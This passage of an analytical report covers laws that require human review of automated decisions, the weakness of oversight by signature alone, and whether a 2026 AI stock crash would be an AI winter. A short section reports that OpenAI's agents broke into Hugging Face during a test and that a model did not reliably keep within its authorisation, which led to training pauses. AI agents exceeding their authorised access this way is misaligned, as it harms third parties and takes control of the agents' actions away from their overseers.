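American officials have been more careful with health insurance. In January 2026 Medicare, the government's insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private contractors use AI to help check whether certain treatments meet its rules. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, and the patient's doctor can then resubmit it or appeal. But because the contractors receive a share of the spending they avert, they have a financial reason to prefer clinicians who quickly agree when the software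 recommends refusal, which is probably a more common threat to human judgment than a virtual minister.

### Laws that require a person

Lawmakers in Europe and California have written rules to keep people involved in some automated decisions.

| Rule | Which decisions | What it requires | Status in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | No decision by software alone, with three exceptions | In force since 2018 |
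| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | High-risk uses, including many in hiring, credit and public benefits | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act" | Dismissal and discipline at work | A person must corroborate the result if the employer relies mainly on software | Signed on 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 |

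Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the decision. If a bank's software refuses a loan, for example, the applicant can ask for a human review, explain her circumstances and contest the result.

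The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have an employee sign whatever the software recommends, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The judges gave more weight to what had determined the outcome than to who had formally made the decision.

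The AI Act is more specific about what oversight involves. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and interpret its output, and they must stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Organisations that use such a system have to give the job to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. (Albania, which hopes to join the EU, is not yet bound by them, as McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes.)

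California's law bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on one, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads time cards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the report to dismiss her.

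The courts will determine how strict this is, since the law doesn't define "primarily relies". TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must supply their own evidence. But the wording quoted in National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also lets them use the data that the software used. A reviewer might satisfy the law by checking that the time cards show twelve absences, without asking the employee's supervisor about them.

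### Whether required approval keeps people in charge

Even if everyone obeys them, these rules leave AI free to do most of the work of running an institution. Article 22 and California's law concern decisions about individuals, so neither prevents an AI from setting a department's budget or choosing its suppliers. A broader California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The law he signed covers only discipline and dismissal. An AI could therefore assign every employee's work and allocate all of the company's money, and the law would require a person only for decisions to discipline or fire someone.

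Other laws reserve formal power for humans. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human, and Albania's court says much the same about public officials. These rules make it very unlikely that an AI will legally hold office in many countries by 2036. But directors can delegate, and a minister who approved every recommendation from a system like Diella would still legally be the one exercising power. In either case, a person has to answer for the decision and so has a reason to read it first, though that reason weakens as the AI's recommendations become more reliable and more numerous.

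Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more money a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get round it, and countries without it may gain an advantage. Events so far partly support this view. Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill, saying it was too broad and burdened companies that used even the most innocuous tools, according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). The EU postponed its oversight duty before it applied. Yet within a year California's legislature passed a narrower bill with the unions' support, and several other states are preparing similar laws, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). This is the kind of resistance Jedlička says the scenario leaves out, and it has produced more rules than existed before, though weaker ones than its supporters wanted.

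An institution can measure whether its reviewers catch an AI's errors. The share of recommendations they overturn is a poor guide by itself. A 1% overturn rate could mean that the AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in ten. The institution could tell the difference by slipping 100 cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue. Reviewers who normally catch every error would find nearly all of them, while those who catch one in ten would find about ten.

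None of the three rules clearly requires such a test. Without it, anyone who judges the strong forecast in 2036 by counting human signatures will probably conclude that people are still in charge, whether or not they are. By that measure, the Dutch officials who examined high-scoring families would also have counted as human decision-makers.

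## Market and funding data: would a crash now be an AI winter?

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. An AI winter is a fall in funding and interest that lasts for years, so a fall in share prices alone isn't one. Share prices, investment, research funding and use don't have to fall together.

When a pension fund sells its Nvidia shares, another investor buys them, and Nvidia loses no money. A crash can still reduce investment in AI later, because a company whose shares have halved must sell twice as many new ones to raise the same sum, so it may build fewer data centres. If it also shrinks its laboratory, research funding falls. Use falls only if customers stop wanting AI or can no longer afford it, and they could keep using existing models for years after developers stopped training new ones.

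### How far share prices fell

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, set a record in early October and then fell more than 11%. By 1 December it was back within 5.3% of the record, according to HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. AI shares dropped again on 4 December. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07, down 1.5% that day but up 6.6% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, closed at 24,186.78, up 4.1% for the year.

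Some AI companies did far worse than the indexes. The Nvidia figures below come from The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026), the figures for the data-centre company CoreWeave come from Katie Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, and the figures for the dot-com crash come from Duncan Weldon's *Is the AI bubble about to go pop*.

| Shares | Fall from peak | Date |
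| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | About 7% | 4 December 2026 |
| Nvidia | About 34% | 1 December 2026 |
| CoreWeave | 70% | 5 November 2026 |
| Nasdaq in the dot-com crash | Almost 80% | Autumn 2002 |

Prices also swung a lot from day to day. On 5 November the Nasdaq lost 5%, its biggest fall in 19 months. On 25 November the market fell steeply in the morning but recovered most of the loss by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

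A Reuters report in The Business Times attributes the November fall to worries about AI companies financing one another, a leadership crisis at Nvidia, and strong Democratic gains in the US midterm elections. None of these showed that AI doesn't work. The drop on 4 December was closer to disappointment. STL.News' *Stock Market Closing Report* (2026) links it to a story about OpenAI's revenue and internal targets, which revived doubts about how fast the industry would grow. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, so investors were selling AI stocks in particular.

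People disagree about whether the shares were too expensive to begin with. Krugman, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, divides the total market value of American shares by GDP. At the end of September this ratio was well above its level at the dot-com peak, and AI companies made up almost half of the S&P 500. He thinks AI might justify high share prices by speeding up growth or by shifting income from workers to profits, but only if the leading AI companies capture those profits, which they may not. If five developers sell nearly identical models, competition could force down the price of those models until most of the benefit goes to customers, and AI shares would then be a bad investment even though AI was very useful.

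Another common measure looks much less alarming. On 1 December the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times. But those expected earnings depend partly on the boom itself, because one company's spending on data centres is revenue for another that sells chips. If earnings were 20% lower than expected, the same share prices would be about 21 times earnings.

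### Two ways to estimate the chance of a crash

The economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied how often American industries crashed after their shares had soared. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% in an industry's shares within two years. Among industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over the previous two years, 19% crashed. The proportion was 54% at 100 points and 81% at 150 points.

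They also found that average returns after a steep rise were not unusually low, because many of the industries that escaped a crash kept rising. Someone who sold whenever an industry soared would have avoided many crashes but also missed many gains. The sample included only about 40 steep rises, so the measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 70%.

The method can understate an AI boom because AI shares make up so much of the market they are compared with. Suppose AI shares are now half of the market and all other shares have stayed flat for two years. If AI shares doubled in that time, the whole market rose by a third, so AI beat it by only 67 percentage points. To beat it by 100 points, AI shares would have needed to rise by 141%.

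Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026) describes a study by Marco Grotteria of London Business School, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis that used old journalism instead of prices to look for signs of a bubble. The researchers had language models search nearly 796,000 articles from The Economist, starting in 1843, for five signs: speculative stories, warnings from regulators, excessive risk-taking, worries about high valuations, and reports of euphoria. They combined these into a monthly index, compared it with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries, and extended it to September 2026.

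Grotteria and Othen's (2026) preferred model gave a 97% probability that an AI bubble existed that month. Two alternative models gave about 40%. All three estimates are far above the historical average, but the large gap between 97% and 40% comes from the choice of method. In *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, they put the 97% figure in their summary and advise leaders to prepare for a crash.

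The 97% is the chance that a bubble exists, with no date for when it will end. The summary at the top of *170 yıllık finans tarihi incelendi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, misreports it as a 97% chance of a crisis by 2026. According to Portfolio, the warning signs often appear months or years before share prices peak.

The researchers tested the index by comparing a randomly chosen month from a bubble with a randomly chosen ordinary month. The index was higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the dot-com bubble, it was higher 94% of the time. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because the language models' training data included information about past crashes. A model given an article about internet shares in 1999 may identify the period and score the article accordingly. It can't do this for September 2026, so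 the estimate for that month is probably less reliable than the tests suggest.

The study also shows that ordinary press warnings are a poor guide to crashes. On average, articles implied a 20% chance of a severe crash within six months, but one followed only 5.7% of the time. An increase in the number of warnings was more informative than the warnings themselves.

Both methods draw on many more cases than the base rate of AI winters does, but those cases are market booms and crashes. They are a good reason to worry that AI shares will fall further, perhaps a long way, and they give almost no information about AI research or use afterwards. Grotteria and his colleagues themselves say that a bubble and a real technological revolution can happen together.

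### Who is paying for the boom

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to figures that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips.

AI funding had started to fall before the market did. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, reports that worldwide AI funding fell 57% in six months, from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. A few giant deals can dominate a quarter, so the trend may be less steep than it looks. The three quarters also total almost $500 billion, nearly twice the corporate AI investment that Stanford counted for all of 2024, though the two totals don't measure quite the same thing.

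The boom also increasingly depends on debt. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley projection that companies will issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. Lenders have become more selective. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose above 16%, which usually indicates distress, and Reuters put the company's chance of defaulting within five years at nearly 63%. If that estimate comes from market prices, as such figures often do, it probably overstates the risk, because investors demand extra return for taking it.

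AI companies also finance one another. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The investment makes sense if the developer later earns the money back, but if it can't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

Martin reports that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found that nearly 29% of AI firms' investment deals are in other AI firms, and that more than half of the investment AI firms receive comes from other AI firms. According to Minevich, Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI, one of its own customers. *This is what a bubble looks like* (Blakeley, 2026) describes a BIS warning from the middle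 of the year that a sharp fall in AI investment could lower asset values and cause a credit crunch, in which even sound borrowers struggle to get loans.

Anthropic's accounts show how much depends on investors' willingness to keep funding losses. DonanımHaber reports that the company had revenue of $16.96 billion and a net loss of $23.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its long-term commitments for data centres, cloud services and computing came to about $895.4 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Companies don't normally have quarterly results audited, and a net loss can include non-cash charges, so the loss may not match the cash Anthropic used. But the company clearly needs either much more revenue or much more outside funding.

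So far it has been able to get that money. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, during the sell-off, at $83 each. They briefly fell below that price, then rose to $110.76 by 1 December. That day Amazon sought to borrow $13 billion, and investors welcomed a $7.2 billion lease between the data-centre company Hut 8 and a developer of leading AI models, The Business Times reports. Raising money had become more expensive for weak companies, but investment had not collapsed.

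### Research funding and use

A cut in research funding would be the closest match to past AI winters, when a few government agencies paid for much of the work and could stop. Companies now pay for most research on large models from revenue and investment, so the research is less vulnerable to a change in one agency's rules but more vulnerable to a fall in the market. Google and Microsoft can support their laboratories with profits from advertising and office software, but a developer that spends more than it earns may have to cut research within months if investors refuse to give it more money.

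The damage would also take time to show, because laboratories hire with money they have already raised and universities set their budgets about a year ahead. The events of October and November are therefore too recent to have had much effect on research funding.

AI use shows no sign of collapse either. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI was still rising slowly in May, and Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the quarter before the crash. Bad news about OpenAI's revenue targets is a problem for its investors, but a company can miss its targets and still grow quickly.

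### The internet after 2000 and expert systems after 1987

The Nasdaq reached 5,048 on 10 March 2000, more than five times its level in 1995. It had lost almost 80% by autumn 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Weldon recalls that investment dried up, consumer spending fell and the United States spent most of 2001 in recession.

Even so, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two thirds in 2005, according to surveys by the Pew Research Center. If AI shares took as long to recover as the Nasdaq did, they would regain their October 2026 peak in about 2041, but AI could have transformed many companies by then.

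After the expert systems boom, customers lost interest along with investors, largely because keeping the rules up to date cost so much. That bust and the dot-com crash differed in whether people still wanted the product at a price that covered its costs. Anyone with an internet connection in 2001 could still send email for almost nothing, regardless of which companies had gone bankrupt.

AI may be cheap now partly because investors are covering the losses, so a crash would probably raise prices. Some customers could easily pay more. The software company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer per month on its main AI tool. If a developer costs $15,000 a month to employ, the tool could double in price and still pay for itself, provided it made the developer's work about 11% more valuable. The studies of programmers make a gain of that size plausible for code, though less certain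 for finished products. A shopkeeper who uses a free chatbot to write advertisements might stop using it if it began to charge.

On this evidence, a crash would probably leave AI in much wider use than expert systems were after 1987. But the dot-com precedent supports the strong forecast less than it seems to. People could open an email account without a board's approval, while a company that wants AI to set its budget must first pay for a reorganisation, which is easy to postpone in a recession.

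An AI crash would also leave behind different equipment from the dot-com crash. Telephone companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, but it stayed useful for decades. Minevich notes that the internet outlived many of the companies that financed it. AI chips become outdated within several years, although the buildings and power connections around them last longer. Cheap second-hand chips would help people run existing models after a crash, but developers would still need new chips to train much better models.

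### How a crash could slow AI down

Credit would probably tighten first. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre. At 7% it would pay $700 million a year in interest, but at CoreWeave's 16% it would pay $1.6 billion, and the project might never make a profit. Borrowing was already expensive for everyone. The yield on ten-year American government debt was 5.08% on 2 December, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Yields eased two days later after a weak jobs report.

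Lenders' losses could spread the damage. Martin quotes Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, whose worst case is that American shares fall by at least 30% and lenders lose up to $200 billion. A $200 billion loss would be about a third of the AI debt that Morgan Stanley expects companies to issue in 2026 alone. Perkins's numbers are partly guesswork, as Martin says, but losses on that scale would make banks and bond investors wary of financing the next data centre, even if its owner was financially sound.

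With fewer data centres, developers would have less computing power for training and experiments. It is uncertain how much this would slow progress, since time horizons grew quickly while OpenAI's pretraining was stalled. As a rough guide, suppose time horizons double every four months, so that AI reaches 99% success on 2,000-hour tasks in November 2030. A slump that halved that pace for three years would delay this to May 2032. If progress stopped completely for six years, the date would be November 2036, and institutions would have almost no time left to hand anything over by the deadline. So a crash would have to be very severe or very long to rule out the necessary abilities by 2036 on its own. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, a three-year slump would move the date from April 2034 to October 2035, leaving less time before the deadline.

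A crash would make hiring harder because AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. An engineer who held $200,000 of Nvidia shares at the October record had about $132,000 at the start of December. Companies can make up the difference in cash, but a developer that is losing money has little to spare. Some researchers would leave the field, and fewer students would enter it. Other researchers would go to the surviving laboratories, or to banks and hospitals that could not afford them during the boom, where they might speed up the adoption of AI.

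Bankruptcies would also make computing cheaper for whoever was left. If a lender seizes a data centre that cost $10 billion and sells it for $3 billion, the new owner can charge much lower rents and still make money. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused projects between 2028 and 2031, and thinks the ones that survive will have cheap power and long contracts with reliable customers. Fewer companies would then control AI, most likely those that can pay for data centres out of profits.

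How employers would respond to a recession is harder to predict. A company short of money has a reason to replace staff with AI. But Krugman expects a burst bubble to cause a worse recession than the one after the dot-com boom, with high unemployment for years. If that happens, people would become cheaper to hire, and companies would have less reason to replace them. Many companies would probably cut both staff and experimental AI projects, and keep the tools that already save them money.

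### Safety pauses and opposition to data centres

AI developers stopped some of their own work in 2026 because they were worried about their systems' behaviour. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September OpenAI paused more training and, according to Reuters, shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Yet Hong was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year.

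Pauses of a few weeks make almost no difference over ten years, but a pause that governments enforced for several years could delay AI as much as a crash, even if investors still wanted to fund it. The base rate of AI winters doesn't help estimate the chance of such a pause. Funders gave up on machine translation in the 1960s because the machines could do too little, whereas OpenAI stopped training because its agents had done things it didn't want them to do. The incidents also weaken the case for giving AI authority, since a developer that can't keep an agent inside a test will struggle to persuade a ministry to let an agent make binding decisions.

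Local opposition could delay construction. In the November midterms, several American states asked voters whether to delay or restrict data centres, and voters sided against the technology companies almost every time, Martin reports. People objected to the energy and water data centres use and did not want them in their neighbourhoods. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities told clients that some projects would move to friendlier states, but that finding new sites, power and permits could cause serious delays and raise costs. A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 8% pays $800 million in interest for each year of delay before the data centre earns any revenue.

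This opposition could make a financial crash more likely, because the projects most exposed to delay often have the most debt. It could also make a crash less severe by stopping companies from building unneeded data centres. Voters are reacting to how fast the industry is growing, and their objections would apply just as much if every AI system worked perfectly.

The votes also make polls on public concern harder to interpret. At the end of 2025, about 0.6% of Americans called technology the country's top problem, fewer than forecasters had expected. But someone who wouldn't give that answer may still vote against a data centre that might raise her electricity bill. National polls could likewise miss resistance to AI in tax offices and courts until a particular office or court tries to introduce it.
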